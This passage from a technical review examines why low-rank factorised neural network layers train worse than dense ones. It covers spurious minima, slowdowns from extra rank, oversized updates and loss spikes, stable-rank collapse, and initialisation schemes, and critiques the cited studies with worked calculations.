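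Under ordinary squared error with independent inputs of equal variance, L can be set to 1, and h is the strength of the strongest direction left out. The layer escapes whenever that direction is stronger than the weakest direction it already has. If the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others, a weak direction in the layer may keep out a much stronger one. If σ is zero, the layer has a spare direction, so any remaining gradient lets it escape. For a convex loss, every spurious minimum therefore uses the full permitted rank.

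### Extra rank can remove spurious minima

*Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (Richard Zhang, 2022) calculates how much extra rank is enough. The Burer–Monteiro factorisation writes a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues as XXᵀ, where X has r columns, and trains X. The theorem compares this search rank r with the true rank r*, the rank of the best full-size matrix.

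The loss must have a curvature of at most L and at least μ in every direction. Their ratio, κ = L/μ, is the condition number. If r is at least r* and

r > ¼(κ − 1)² r*,

there are no spurious minima. Conversely, when r is at most ¼(κ − 1)² + r* − 1 but below full rank, some loss with that condition number has one. The table applies both formulas to a true rank of 2 in a large matrix.

| Condition number | Spurious minima possible up to rank | Ruled out from rank |
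|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 11 | 26 | 51 |
| 101 | 2,501 | 5,001 |

The theorem does not settle the question for ranks between the two columns. If the condition number is below 3, no extra rank is needed. Full rank is always enough, so the guarantee in the last row is useless for a matrix of width 4096.

Richard Zhang also tested a 5 by 5 problem with a true rank of 2 and a known spurious minimum at rank 3. Gradient descent with momentum failed in about 95 of 100 runs at rank 3 and in none at rank 4. All the runs started very close to the bad point, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often training fails from ordinary random starts. For this problem's condition number of about 3.8, the theorem guarantees success only at rank 5, but rank 4 was enough in these runs.

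In these problems, a matrix of rank r* already achieves the lowest possible loss, so extra rank only makes that loss easier to reach. A layer may therefore need a higher rank during training than its final weights have, and a low-rank network may do poorly even when its rank is high enough to represent a good solution. This may be another reason why a dense network can compress well after training while a network trained at the compressed rank does worse.

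The theorem applies only when the search rank is at least r*, so it gives no guarantee if the best dense matrix has a higher rank than the low-rank layer allows, which may be common in language models. It also requires a minimum curvature, which cross-entropy lacks because p(1 − p) approaches zero for confident predictions. Frobenius decay adds some curvature, but with a weak penalty the condition number stays very high. At a condition number of 250, the guarantee requires a search rank about 15,500 times r*.

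### Extra rank can also slow training

A problem without spurious minima can still take a long time to solve. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (Xiong, Ding and Du, 2023) studies how quickly gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. When the matrix is modeled as a symmetric product XXᵀ of exactly the right rank, the squared error eventually falls exponentially with the number of steps T, but with extra rank it falls no faster than 1/T².

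The slow part of training is removing the directions that the solution does not need. As shown earlier, their singular values shrink slowly when the factors are balanced, and each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the last.

Training two separate factors can converge faster if they are unequal. If each factor is a single number, the difference between their squares stays constant during training, so unequal factors cannot both shrink to zero. The larger factor keeps pushing the smaller one towards zero, and their product shrinks exponentially. Xiong and colleagues prove that with extra rank and small random factors of scale α, the error falls exponentially at a rate proportional to α². Halving the initial scale can make this final phase take four times as long. They also propose making the factors unequal near the end of training, so that the rate no longer depends on α.

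In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) found a case in which higher rank often made training harder. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry forward an internal state, here of 128 units. One task was to remember an angle during a delay of 50 to 400 steps, and the other was to track an angle from a changing speed signal. They factorised the recurrent matrices at ranks 8, 16, 24 and 32 and trained the networks for 200 epochs.

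Networks of rank 32 often learned more slowly than networks of rank 8. The difference was clearest in the memory task, where the rank-32 networks' loss stayed flat for long periods and varied widely between random seeds. Neither task needed many directions, since after training about two singular values accounted for 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of the recurrent weights in the memory task, and about four did in the tracking task.

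Gu and colleagues blame the larger number of equivalent factor pairs and flat saddles at rank 32. Equivalent pairs alone need not slow training, because the gradient has no component along changes that leave the loss the same. Slow removal of useless directions is also a doubtful explanation, because the group used Adam, which can shrink those directions much faster than gradient descent can.

Initialisation may matter more. The group forced every entry of the factors to be positive and started the entries at about 0.31 at every rank. At rank r, each entry of the product is a sum of r positive terms, so it averages about 0.8 at rank 8 and 3.2 at rank 32. The higher-rank networks therefore started with recurrent weights about four times as large, which could itself make training unstable.

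This result is consistent with Richard Zhang's theorem, which concerns a different problem and does not guarantee fast training. It is also a poor guide to language models, because even rank 8 was more than these tasks needed. By contrast, doubling the rank in Wei and colleagues' language models cut the gap to dense training by more than half.

### What carries over to transformers

A transformer has nonlinear functions between its layers, so its loss is not convex in the weights even when every layer is dense. Dense nonlinear networks can have spurious minima too. The theorems therefore can't establish that a low-rank transformer has bad minima that its dense counterpart lacks.

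Kawaguchi extends the linear result to networks with a simple nonlinearity, but only by assuming that each path through the network is active at random, independently of the inputs and weights. In a real network, whether a path is active depends on both. The classifier that started from a random rank-20 subspace and got stuck shows that nonlinear low-rank networks can get trapped in bad minima in practice.

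Even a nonlinear model without bad minima can be hard to train. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine inputs by multiplication as well as addition. It gives a computer-checked proof that if the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum that uses the smallest possible weights for its function is global.

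These networks can represent parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), but gradient descent can't learn it efficiently. Furman and colleagues show that a half-learned solution for n bits can sit at a saddle where the loss changes with the (n/2)th power of the distance from it, or a higher power. For 20 bits, a step of 0.1 would change the loss by roughly one part in ten billion. They prove that all the poor critical points occur where some part of the network uses less than its full rank, so unused rank does not guarantee a quick escape in nonlinear models.

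The escape condition for a single layer still applies to low-rank transformers, because it needs only a smooth loss and holds with all other layers fixed. At any local minimum, the spectral norm of each layer's H is at most Lσ, where L is now the largest curvature near that point. But language-model runs usually end while the loss is still falling, often after a single pass through the data. Slow progress along saddles and weak directions could therefore explain much of the optimisation gap, even if training never reaches a spurious minimum.

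## Measurements taken inside training runs

In theory, low-rank training could go wrong through steps of the wrong size, slow growth of weak directions, or bad local minima. Measurements taken during training can show which of these problems occur in practice. But a large weight norm and a jump in the loss can appear together without one causing the other. The evidence for a cause is stronger where researchers changed the measured quantity and the loss then changed.

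### The size of weight updates

Janson and colleagues trained low-rank and dense transformers with AdamW and measured the spectral norm of the change each step made to a weight matrix. In the low-rank network, that matrix is the product UVᵀ. In the output projection of the fourth attention layer, the low-rank updates were 10 to 30 times as large as the dense ones.

A large weight update can change activations a lot. Changing an m × n matrix W by ΔW changes the output for an input x by Δy = ΔWx. The root mean square (RMS) of a vector measures the typical size of its entries. If x has an RMS of at most one, the RMS of Δy is at most √(n/m) times the spectral norm of ΔW. For a square matrix, where √(n/m) is one, an update with a spectral norm of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1. An update 30 times as large can change it by as much as 3, which is more than the size of the input. Later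 layers may then receive inputs very different from those they have learned to process.

The output changes this much only if the input lies along the direction that ΔW stretches most. If ΔW has rank one and the input is random, the typical change in a layer of width 768 is about 28 times smaller. But each gradient is a sum of terms built from the layer's inputs, so updates tend to act strongly on inputs that the layer often receives. Janson's group also measured the activation changes directly, over 8,000 steps of training a low-rank model with 94 million parameters. Under AdamW, the activation changes grew very rapidly, as did the spectral norms of W and its updates.

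A rough calculation shows how growing factors could produce such updates. In this model, the attention matrices are 768 by 768 and have rank 192. Adam changes each entry by at most roughly the learning rate η, so a dense step has a spectral norm of at most about 768η. A step on the factors changes the product by at most about 384η times the sum of the factors' spectral norms. If training starts from the truncated SVD of a random matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, that sum is about 2.1, and the two limits are nearly equal. As the factors grow, only the low-rank limit rises. A higher learning rate, or steps that come closer to the limit, could also contribute to the measured difference.

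Janson's group attributes the growth to the freedom to scale one factor up and the other down by the same number without changing W. This can't be the whole explanation, because the norm of W grew too.

With Spectron, which limits how much each update changes the product of the factors, all three quantities stayed bounded and the final loss was lower. This supports the view that oversized updates do harm, but Spectron also equalises the singular values of each factor's update, which may help for other reasons.

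### Loss spikes and slow starts

Wei and colleagues found that loss spikes coincided with large gradient norms. Their largest model, made by replacing the feedforward layers of a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model with low-rank ones, had both loss spikes and a slow start.

The step on a product, −η(GVVᵀ + UUᵀG), can produce both problems. The factors multiply each component of the gradient by some number k, which is always one in a dense layer. If the loss has curvature h in a direction, a step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηkh. The table shows what happens when ηh is 0.5.

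| k | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | falls tenfold in 91 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | falls tenfold in 4 steps |
| 5 | −1.5 | overshoots and grows by half at every step |

Since k depends on the size of the factors, which usually grow, a run can start slowly and become unstable later at the same learning rate.

Rank also affects k. For random factors, the largest eigenvalue of VVᵀ tends to be smaller at low rank, and the average eigenvalue, which describes a typical gradient component, depends on rank even more. At a width of 768 and a standard deviation of 0.02, raising the rank from 64 to 512 increases the largest eigenvalue from 0.51 to 1.01 and the average from 0.026 to 0.205. This fits the slow learning at low rank and the spikes at higher rank in the small models that Wei's group trained.

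However, these norms come from freshly drawn random matrices rather than trained factors. The group's low-rank models also used spectral initialisation, which gives VVᵀ the same largest eigenvalue at every rank, so only the average eigenvalue rises with rank. Initial factor norms therefore explain slow learning at low rank better than they explain spikes at higher rank, unless the higher-rank factors also grow more during training. The link between spikes and gradient norms is also ambiguous. The gradient for U is GV, which can grow because V is large or because the loss jumped for some other reason and increased G.

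Self-guided training removed the spikes in a small model and made it learn faster, but only by adding a dense matrix. Wei's group ran a more direct test on layers made of two block-diagonal matrices. Starting these with all singular values equal to one, instead of with random entries, lowered perplexity from 27.24 to 25.33. The dense model reached 23.24, so the size and evenness of the initial factors accounted for about half the gap. These layers can have full rank, though, so low-rank layers might respond differently.

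Work on LoRA also links small factors to slow learning. LoRA starts one factor at zero, so the other, A, determines how fast the layer first learns. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation* that if the entries of A have variance 1/n, where n is the input width, the weights attached to each input learn at r/n of the dense rate on average, where r is the rank. At rank 64 and width 4096, that is 1/64. Rescaling A to restore the full rate brought early gradient norms close to those of full fine-tuning and sped up training. Rescaling it only once, at the start, gave most of the benefit. LoRA keeps a frozen dense matrix, but the same equation describes a low-rank layer's first steps.

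### Dense models become unstable too

Janson's group describes the growth in updates as "exclusive to low-rank factorized training", but loss spikes also occur in dense training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) studies ordinary LLaMA-2 models with 170 million parameters. Their loss landscape is extremely sharp early in training, so a high learning rate without a long enough warm-up causes spikes and plateaus.

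Training can also fail much later. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied four language models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, all of which collapsed when trained with AdamW. Three have ordinary attention matrices, and the fourth uses a compressed form of attention in alternate layers.

Before a collapse, the stable rank of the weight matrices fell. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm:

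stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁².

The stable rank of a weight matrix is its squared Frobenius norm (the sum of its squared singular values) divided by its squared spectral norm (the square of its largest singular value). For singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 30/16, or about 1.9. It is low when a few directions dominate. If the Frobenius norm stays fixed while the stable rank falls from 100 to 4, the spectral norm grows fivefold.

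In the 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank of the early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000. Gradients then began to explode, and training collapsed around step 30,000. Neighbouring layers also became more aligned, meaning that the direction in which one layer's output varied most came closer to the direction the next layer amplified most.

Together, these changes can make gradients grow exponentially with depth. Ren's group derives a total amplification of at least (aM)ᴸ/a across L layers, where M is the factor by which each layer amplifies its strongest direction and a is the alignment. For 24 layers, (aM)ᴸ is about 80 when aM is 1.2, but only 0.08 when aM is 0.9. The theorem as printed is too strong, because even with three layers, a weaker direction's contribution can cancel that of the strongest one when a is about 0.7. The bound is nearly right when a is close to one. Ren's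 group presents this mechanism as sufficient to cause failure, but not as the only cause.

The group also tested this by changing the singular values during training. Every 100 steps, the MSign optimiser makes all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix equal, then restores the matrix's Frobenius norm. This prevented collapse in all four models. In the two smallest, applying it only to the attention layers was enough to prevent collapse, but applying it only to the feedforward layers was not. This is good evidence that concentrated singular values contribute to the failures. But with the Frobenius norm fixed, raising the stable rank also lowers the spectral norm, so either change could explain the result.

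Low stable rank does not always lead to failure. In *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026), the loss of a 12-layer transformer jumped from 4 to 7 near step 85,800, just as stable rank dropped sharply. A second run at half the learning rate stayed stable, though its stable rank also fell early and remained low.

Low-rank layers start with a somewhat lower stable rank than dense ones. A random 768 by 768 matrix has a stable rank of about 192, and truncating it to rank 192 lowers its stable rank to about 120. At the same Frobenius norm, the truncated matrix has a spectral norm about 27% higher. If falling stable rank causes instability, low-rank layers may be more vulnerable, but the initial difference is modest.

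The two studies of collapsing models didn't measure the size of weight updates, so they don't contradict Janson's measurements. Growing factors are an additional source of instability in low-rank training, but spikes and collapse alone don't show that this growth caused them.

### Rank during training

Some methods choose each layer's rank during training and can lose useful directions. Dynamic low-rank training (DLRT) writes W as USVᵀ, where S is a small r by r matrix, and repeatedly drops directions with small singular values. *Stabilizing the Dynamic Low-Rank Training* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied DLRT to VGG19 on CIFAR-100, starting with about 70% compression. Every layer fell to its lowest rank within 100 epochs, and test accuracy was 25.9 points below the dense network's. Training accuracy also stalled far below the dense network's. Xu's group takes this as a sign that the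 network had too little capacity after DLRT cut its ranks, rather than that it was overfitting.

The group thinks DLRT collapsed because it ignores how discarded directions would have changed the ones it keeps. If a dense network's weights are truncated at every moment of training, this influence is proportional to s/(σ² − s²), where σ is a kept singular value and s a discarded one. With σ = 1, the expression is 0.1 for s = 0.1 but 4.7 for s = 0.9, so the omission matters most when DLRT discards strong directions. The group's new method feeds the strongest discarded directions back into the next step, and it trained successfully where DLRT had collapsed. It also adjusts how readily each layer drops directions, which may explain part of the improvement.

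When a network's rank is limited, its effective rank can show whether it is using all the directions it has. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) trains small networks on addition modulo 97. All three networks with a rank limit of 96 learned the task, and their effective rank was about 63. The three limited to rank 16 did not learn it. Their average test accuracy was 55%, and their effective rank was 15.8, so they were using almost every available direction. Rank 16 may be too low for the task, but a network stuck in a bad minimum could also use its full rank.

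In this task, a factorised layer with a rank limit of 128 generalised after 2,000 steps, while the unfactorised layer needed about 12,800.

### The solutions that related methods reach

Shivagunde and colleagues compared dense training with five alternatives at 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. Only CoLA and SLTrain restrict the final weights, and neither uses the plain product UVᵀ. The other three, GaLore, Fira and ReLoRA, produce dense weights. Fira extends GaLore by also using the part of the gradient that GaLore discards. ReLoRA repeatedly merges low-rank updates into the dense weights and starts new ones.

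The table gives results at 350 million parameters. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension, and BLiMP tests grammar. The mean is the unweighted average of all 11 task scores.

| Method | Final weights | Perplexity | Mean score | ReCoRD | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | dense | 19.43 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 79.5 |
| GaLore | dense | 19.87 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 77.1 |
| Fira | dense | 17.40 | 42.8 | 47.0 | 76.2 |
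| ReLoRA | dense | 29.99 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 76.6 |
| SLTrain | low-rank plus sparse | 20.64 | 42.8 | 52.2 | 78.7 |
| CoLA | thin matrices with a nonlinearity between | 19.58 | 43.4 | 55.5 | 78.2 |

The group measured sharpness by moving the weights in 100 random directions and averaging the rise in loss. The paper's summary describes dense networks as sharper than low-rank ones by this measure, but ReLoRA's networks were 10 to 100 times sharper than the others at every size. CoLA's largest network grew steadily sharper during training, while most of the others flattened before sharpening again.

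Moving each matrix along its strongest singular direction changed the order of flatness. The dense networks were then flatter than those trained with GaLore, CoLA or ReLoRA. Fira's networks were the flattest, even though their largest singular values reached about 40 at 350 million parameters, compared with 4 to 7 for dense training.

Neither ranking is strong evidence of the quality of a solution, because sharpness depends on the scale of the weights. For example, rescaling the factors in a plain product UVᵀ changes the curvature but not what the network computes. Shivagunde's group notes that how to normalise such comparisons is still an open question.

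The group also measured loss barriers by moving in a straight line from one trained network's weights to another's. Along the way, the loss rose to about 2 to 8 nats above the average of the two endpoints. An increase of 2 nats multiplies perplexity by more than seven. The barriers between methods grew during training. Fira's networks had the lowest barriers to the dense ones, and SLTrain's were the most isolated. CoLA is missing from this comparison because its layers don't multiply out to a single matrix.

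High barriers show that the networks lie far apart in weight space, but not that the rank limits caused the separation. Two dense networks trained from different random seeds can also have a high barrier between them, for example because similar hidden units appear in a different order. The study has only one run per method and size, so it has no barrier between two dense runs of the same size to compare against.

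Activations moved further from the dense network's in later layers as training went on, although the final layer reduced the difference. GaLore is the closest match to the dense network in the paper's summary, but in its detailed results the closest is ReLoRA, which had by far the worst perplexity. CoLA's activations were almost perpendicular to the dense network's in every layer, yet its perplexity at 350 million parameters was only 0.15 higher than the dense network's. Two networks can store the same information in different coordinates, so similarity to a dense network's activations is a poor measure of quality.

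The singular values are more relevant evidence. In the attention layers' value and output matrices, the changes learned by CoLA, SLTrain and ReLoRA had fewer small singular values than those learned by dense training. Slow learning of weak directions would have this effect, but so would CoLA's limited width.

Perplexity predicted downstream scores well overall, but not on every task. Across 90 checkpoints, its predictions for a model size left out of the fit correlated at 0.87 with the mean score. Adding eight measures of geometry, singular values and activations raised the correlation to 0.91. The group chose those eight because their correlations with the scores had the same sign at all three sizes, so selection may account for some of the gain.

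Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size, but at 350 million parameters it had the lowest grammar score and CoLA had the highest mean score. CoLA's lead over Fira is 0.6 points, about the standard error of a single model's mean, and it disappears if ReCoRD is excluded. On ReCoRD, where each score has a standard error of about half a point, CoLA beat the dense network by 10 points, although their perplexities were almost the same.

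## Experiments on initialisation

Initialisation is the easiest part of low-rank training to change. It takes one calculation per layer before the first step and leaves the network's shape, rank and training length unchanged. Any reduction in training loss from a new initialisation is therefore part of the optimisation gap. But a new initialisation usually changes the size of the factors, the balance between them and the directions they span all at once, so it can be hard to tell which change helped.

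### What spectral initialisation preserves

Spectral initialisation, as Khodak and colleagues define it, draws a full m by n matrix W at random, as for a dense layer, and splits its rank-r truncated SVD evenly between the factors U and V. The factors are therefore balanced, and their product is the closest rank-r matrix to W.

The product keeps the largest singular value of W. Dense initialisation schemes are designed to stop signals from growing as they pass through many layers, and Khodak's group argues that truncation preserves this property. Truncation also discards the directions that W shrinks most.

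Signals could still shrink even if this argument is correct. A large square matrix truncated to a tenth of full rank keeps only 31% of its squared Frobenius norm, so for a random input, the layer's output is about 56% as large as a dense layer's. After ten such layers without normalisation or skip connections, the output would be about 0.3% as large as that of ten dense layers.

The naive alternative is to draw the entries of U and V independently. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) discusses how to choose their variances so that signals pass stably through the product. Each entry of UVᵀ is a sum of r products, so if the entries of U have variance a and those of V have variance b, each entry of UVᵀ has variance rab. Matching a dense layer whose weights have variance 1/n requires ab = 1/(rn), which does not determine the ratio of a to b.

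The common He rule overshoots this target. It gives each weight a variance of two divided by the layer's number of inputs, where the two makes up for a ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. If both factors follow the rule, the product has variance r × (2/n) × (2/r) = 4/n, twice that of a dense layer, because the rule compensates for two ReLUs and there is none between the factors.

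Independent factors also produce more uneven singular values. The table shows what random-matrix theory predicts for large square matrices with Gaussian entries. The last two columns give the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one.

| Rank ratio r/n | Squared norm that truncation keeps | Spread, spectral | Spread, independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 2.5 | 12 |
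| 0.25 | 62% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Under gradient descent, strong directions learn faster than weak ones. Spectral initialisation therefore starts the r directions at more similar speeds.

### Gains in image networks and transformers

In 2022, Kamalakara and colleagues compared He-initialised factors with spectral initialisation and with "spectral ones", a variant that keeps the singular vectors but sets every singular value to one. The rank column gives the fraction of full rank. The image results are accuracies, and the GPT-2 result on LM1B, the billion-word benchmark, is a perplexity.

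| Network and data | Rank | Dense | He | Spectral | Spectral ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 81.08 | 77.94 | 79.84 | 79.07 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 81.08 | 80.37 | 81.35 | 81.27 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 81.08 | 80.87 | 81.53 | 81.61 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.3 | 76.39 | 75.26 | 75.77 | 75.71 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 76.39 | 75.97 | 76.13 | 75.98 |
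| GPT-2, LM1B | 0.62 | 37.67 | 39.6 | 38.78 | 38.47 |

On CIFAR-100, spectral initialisation closes 61% of the gap to the dense network at rank 0.1, and the low-rank network outperforms the dense one at ranks 0.2 and 0.3. On ImageNet, spectral initialisation closes 45% of the gap at rank 0.3 and 38% at rank 0.5. For the language model, it lowers the loss by 0.021 nats, which closes 42% of the 0.050-nat gap.

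The smaller differences may be noise, since the paper reports no variation between runs. At rank 0.2, the spectral network leads the dense one by 0.27 points, but doubling its learning rate changed its accuracy by 0.26 points. The language model was also only mildly compressed. If the rank is a fraction of the smaller dimension, its feedforward layers kept 78% of their parameters, so compression could do little harm.

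It's also unclear whether initialisation was the only thing that changed. Five of the six spectral results in this comparison reappear in the paper's regularisation tests as runs with Frobenius decay, the penalty on the product UVᵀ. The paper does not state which penalty the He runs used. The He runs beat those with ordinary weight decay in all four image settings where both appear, by up to 4.8 points, which suggests they used Frobenius decay too. In that case the comparison is fair, but it shows only what spectral initialisation adds to Frobenius decay.

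In 2021, Khodak and colleagues had found much weaker effects in image networks. In a VGG19 with 10% of the dense network's parameters, spectral initialisation raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.32% to 63.77%, closing 13% of the gap to the dense network. With 5% of the parameters, it closed 19%. On ResNet32, it lowered accuracy unless they combined it with Frobenius decay.

Their Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with 6.7% of the dense parameters, had an error of 5.31% with ordinary initialisation of the factors and 5.49% with spectral initialisation. With Frobenius decay, the errors were 3.89% and 3.86%, respectively. In both cases, the difference between the two initialisations is well within the variation between runs.

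The two groups split convolutions differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Khodak's group replaced each 3 by 3 convolution with two one-dimensional ones, while Kamalakara's group used a 3 by 3 convolution followed by a 1 by 1 convolution. Their ordinary initialisations may also have differed in scale, and a badly scaled one leaves more room for improvement.

The effect was much larger in a transformer. Khodak and colleagues trained one on IWSLT-14, a translation task, with all its linear and embedding layers factorised. Spectral initialisation gave a "strong boost" with either kind of weight decay, and Frobenius decay did not work at all without this initialisation. The paper shows this only in a graph.

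Spectral initialisation had little effect on the matrix products already present in every attention layer, such as the product of the query and key matrices. Khodak and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers had already tuned the standard initialisation for these products. The translation model was trained with stochastic gradient descent, where the size of the factors strongly affects how each step changes their product. The effect is weaker with Adam, so language models trained with Adam may benefit less from well-scaled initialisation.

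### Whether directions matter more than magnitudes

Setting all singular values to one gave mixed results. It closed 58% of the language model's gap, but did worse than ordinary spectral initialisation on ImageNet at both ranks and on CIFAR-100 at ranks 0.1 (by 0.77 points) and 0.2. The results only partly support the conclusion of Kamalakara and colleagues that the directions of the singular vectors matter and their magnitudes do not.

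Setting the singular values to one is also a weak test, because they were already nearly equal. For a 3 by 3 convolution with as many input as output channels, the matrix that Kamalakara's group factorised is nine times as tall as it is wide. With He initialisation, its singular values lie between about 0.94 and 1.89 before truncation, and truncation keeps only the upper end of that range. Replacing them with ones mostly scales the matrix down, which in a network with normalisation mainly changes the effective step size.

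The directions also cannot explain why spectral initialisation beat ordinary factors. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries has no preferred directions, because rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. The same holds for the product of two independent Gaussian factors. Both methods therefore start the layer in equally random subspaces that do not depend on the data. The starting points differ in overall size, in how even the singular values are and in how well balanced the factors are, so the improvement must come from one or more of these.

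Kamalakara's group also disputes Khodak and colleagues' explanation that the factors hardly distort the gradient because the singular values of a typical random matrix are close enough to one. The objection is right for low-rank layers, because a thin U gives UUᵀ many zero eigenvalues, so UUᵀ always removes part of the gradient. But Khodak's group made the argument only for factors wide enough to reach full rank.

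### Orthonormal starts

Setting every singular value to one makes the columns of each factor orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length one. Together, the two terms of the gradient step, GVVᵀ and UUᵀG, then multiply each component of the gradient by 0, 1 or 2, so no direction starts with a large advantage.

Wei and colleagues found a gain from orthonormal initialisation in layers with two block-diagonal factors. Spectral initialisation doesn't suit those layers, because the SVD of a random matrix produces factors that aren't block-diagonal. They also tried orthonormal initialisation in layers with one block-diagonal and one dense factor. Both tests used a four-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, where the dense version reached a perplexity of 23.24.

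| Layer | Random start | Orthonormal start | Share of the loss gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two block-diagonal factors | 27.24 | 25.33 | 46% |
| One block-diagonal and one dense factor | 28.25 | 26.63 | 30% |

The first design can have full rank, but the second has rank at most 128 because it passes its input through 128 intermediate values in a model of width 768. The starting values therefore matter under a rank limit too, although a layer with two dense thin factors might respond differently to them.

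The orthonormal start could again help because of the size of its initial weights. If the random entries had a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the group's dense models, the average eigenvalue of VVᵀ for a 192 by 192 block would be about 0.08. With an orthonormal start, the average is one, which makes that part of the gradient step about 13 times larger. The group reports this comparison at only one learning rate, 0.001, so a higher rate might have given the random start some of the same benefit.

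### Signals passing through many low-rank layers

A start that is well scaled for one layer can still go wrong over many. Nait Saada and Tanner (2023), in *On the Initialisation of Wide Low-Rank Feedforward Neural Networks*, calculated what happens to signals in wide networks with random low-rank weights and no skip connections. On average, each layer multiplies the squared size of a small change in its input by

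χ = γσ² × (mean squared slope of the activation function),

where γ is the rank divided by the width and σ² sets the variance of the weights. If χ is below one, the differences between inputs vanish with depth, and if it is above one, they explode. Researchers call the boundary at χ = 1 the edge of chaos.

Lowering the rank of a dense network at this boundary moves it below the boundary. When the rank is a quarter of the width, χ becomes 1/4, and ten layers shrink squared differences by a factor of about a million. Multiplying the weight variance by four restores the average.

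Rescaling does not restore the spread around that average. To measure it, Nait Saada and Tanner used the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the network's input change its output. If its squared singular values vary widely, the network amplifies some changes and almost erases others. In a linear network of L layers, scaled so that the squared singular values have a mean of one, their variance is L/γ with Gaussian weights and L(1/γ − 1) with orthogonal ones. The table gives the values for 32 layers.

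| Rank ratio γ | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 128 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 288 |

At full rank, orthogonal weights pass on every signal undistorted. Below full rank, they lose most of this advantage.

Some of the spread is unavoidable because a low-rank layer maps many input directions to zero. The rest arises because each layer reads from a random subspace that only partly overlaps the one the previous layer wrote to. If the two subspaces matched at every layer, r directions would pass undistorted through a linear network of any depth. At a rank ratio of 0.25, the variance would then be 3 instead of 96.

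Nait Saada and Tanner checked their formulas only on random, untrained networks, so they don't estimate the loss this spread causes. *Beyond IID weights* extends a related result to low-rank weights, showing that very wide random networks still behave like Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model of random functions. Theorists can therefore analyse low-rank starting points with the same tools as dense ones. Transformers, however, have skip connections and normalisation, which keep signals from depending entirely on a chain of narrow layers.

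### A subspace chosen from the first gradient

The initialisations discussed so far do not depend on the data. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, by Alec Xu, Can Yaras and colleagues, instead uses one gradient calculation to choose directions that suit the task. This method produced the low-rank clothing classifier that matched its dense counterpart.

It is based on a theorem about a dense network with one hidden layer, d inputs and K outputs, where K is less than half of d. Gradient descent on squared error trains the first weight matrix W, while the second stays fixed. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. W starts as a rotation multiplied by a small number ε, or the equivalent if W isn't square.

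Because W starts small, every hidden unit receives inputs near zero. A smooth activation function is almost a straight line there, so its slope is nearly the same for every training example. The error coming back from the output layer also has only K components per example, so the gradient of W is close to a matrix of rank K. This argument doesn't hold for ReLU, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, however small the inputs are. The jump spreads the gradient over many more directions.

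The first gradient thus has K strong input directions and K strong output directions. The theorem's subspace contains 2K input directions, made up of the K strong ones and the K that the initial weights send to the strong outputs. The first gradient has almost no effect on any input direction outside this subspace, and the output that the initial weights produce from such a direction has almost no component along the strong output directions. W therefore keeps acting on these inputs almost as it did at the start.

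The theorem bounds how fast the rest of W can change. In one step with learning rate η, the change, divided by the square root of p = d − 2K, is at most a constant times

η√(σ₁²A²/p + σ²_{K+1}).

Here σ₁ and σ_{K+1} are the largest and the (K+1)th singular values of the current gradient, and A measures how far its K strongest directions have turned since the start. The bound is small while the gradient stays close to rank K and keeps pointing the same way, which the theorem does not guarantee. A corollary shows that the bound shrinks as training converges, but it assumes the gradient decays exponentially, which the group observed in experiments but did not prove.

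Alec Xu's group then trained dense four-layer networks on artificial data with 32 input dimensions and 4 classes. With stochastic gradient descent, the weights changed mostly within the predicted subspaces. The same was true with Adam and Muon, but to a lesser extent.

To turn this into a low-rank network, the group proceeds as follows:

1. Initialise a dense network whose hidden layers are scaled rotations.
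2. Run the data forwards and backwards through it once to obtain the gradient of the first layer.
3. Compute the 2K-dimensional subspace and use a basis for it as the input matrix V.
4. Multiply V by the initial weight matrices of the hidden layers in turn and undo the scaling. The result is the output matrix U.

The low-rank network computes the 2K numbers Vᵀx and passes them through small 2K by 2K layers with activation functions between them. U then expands the result to full width before the final layer. Training adjusts all of these matrices. For a three-layer network of width 784, the set-up takes about as much arithmetic as 13 dense training steps. A dense warm-up also finds useful directions, but it can take a tenth of the training run.

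### Tests on clothing and photographs

On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, K is 10, so all the information about an image has to pass through 20 directions. Alec Xu's group started training at angles from 0 to 90 degrees away from the chosen subspace and averaged five runs at each angle. The final results were nearly identical for angles up to 45 degrees. Training got stuck at a worse loss at 60 degrees and a still worse one at 75, and at 90 degrees the network never did better than random guessing.

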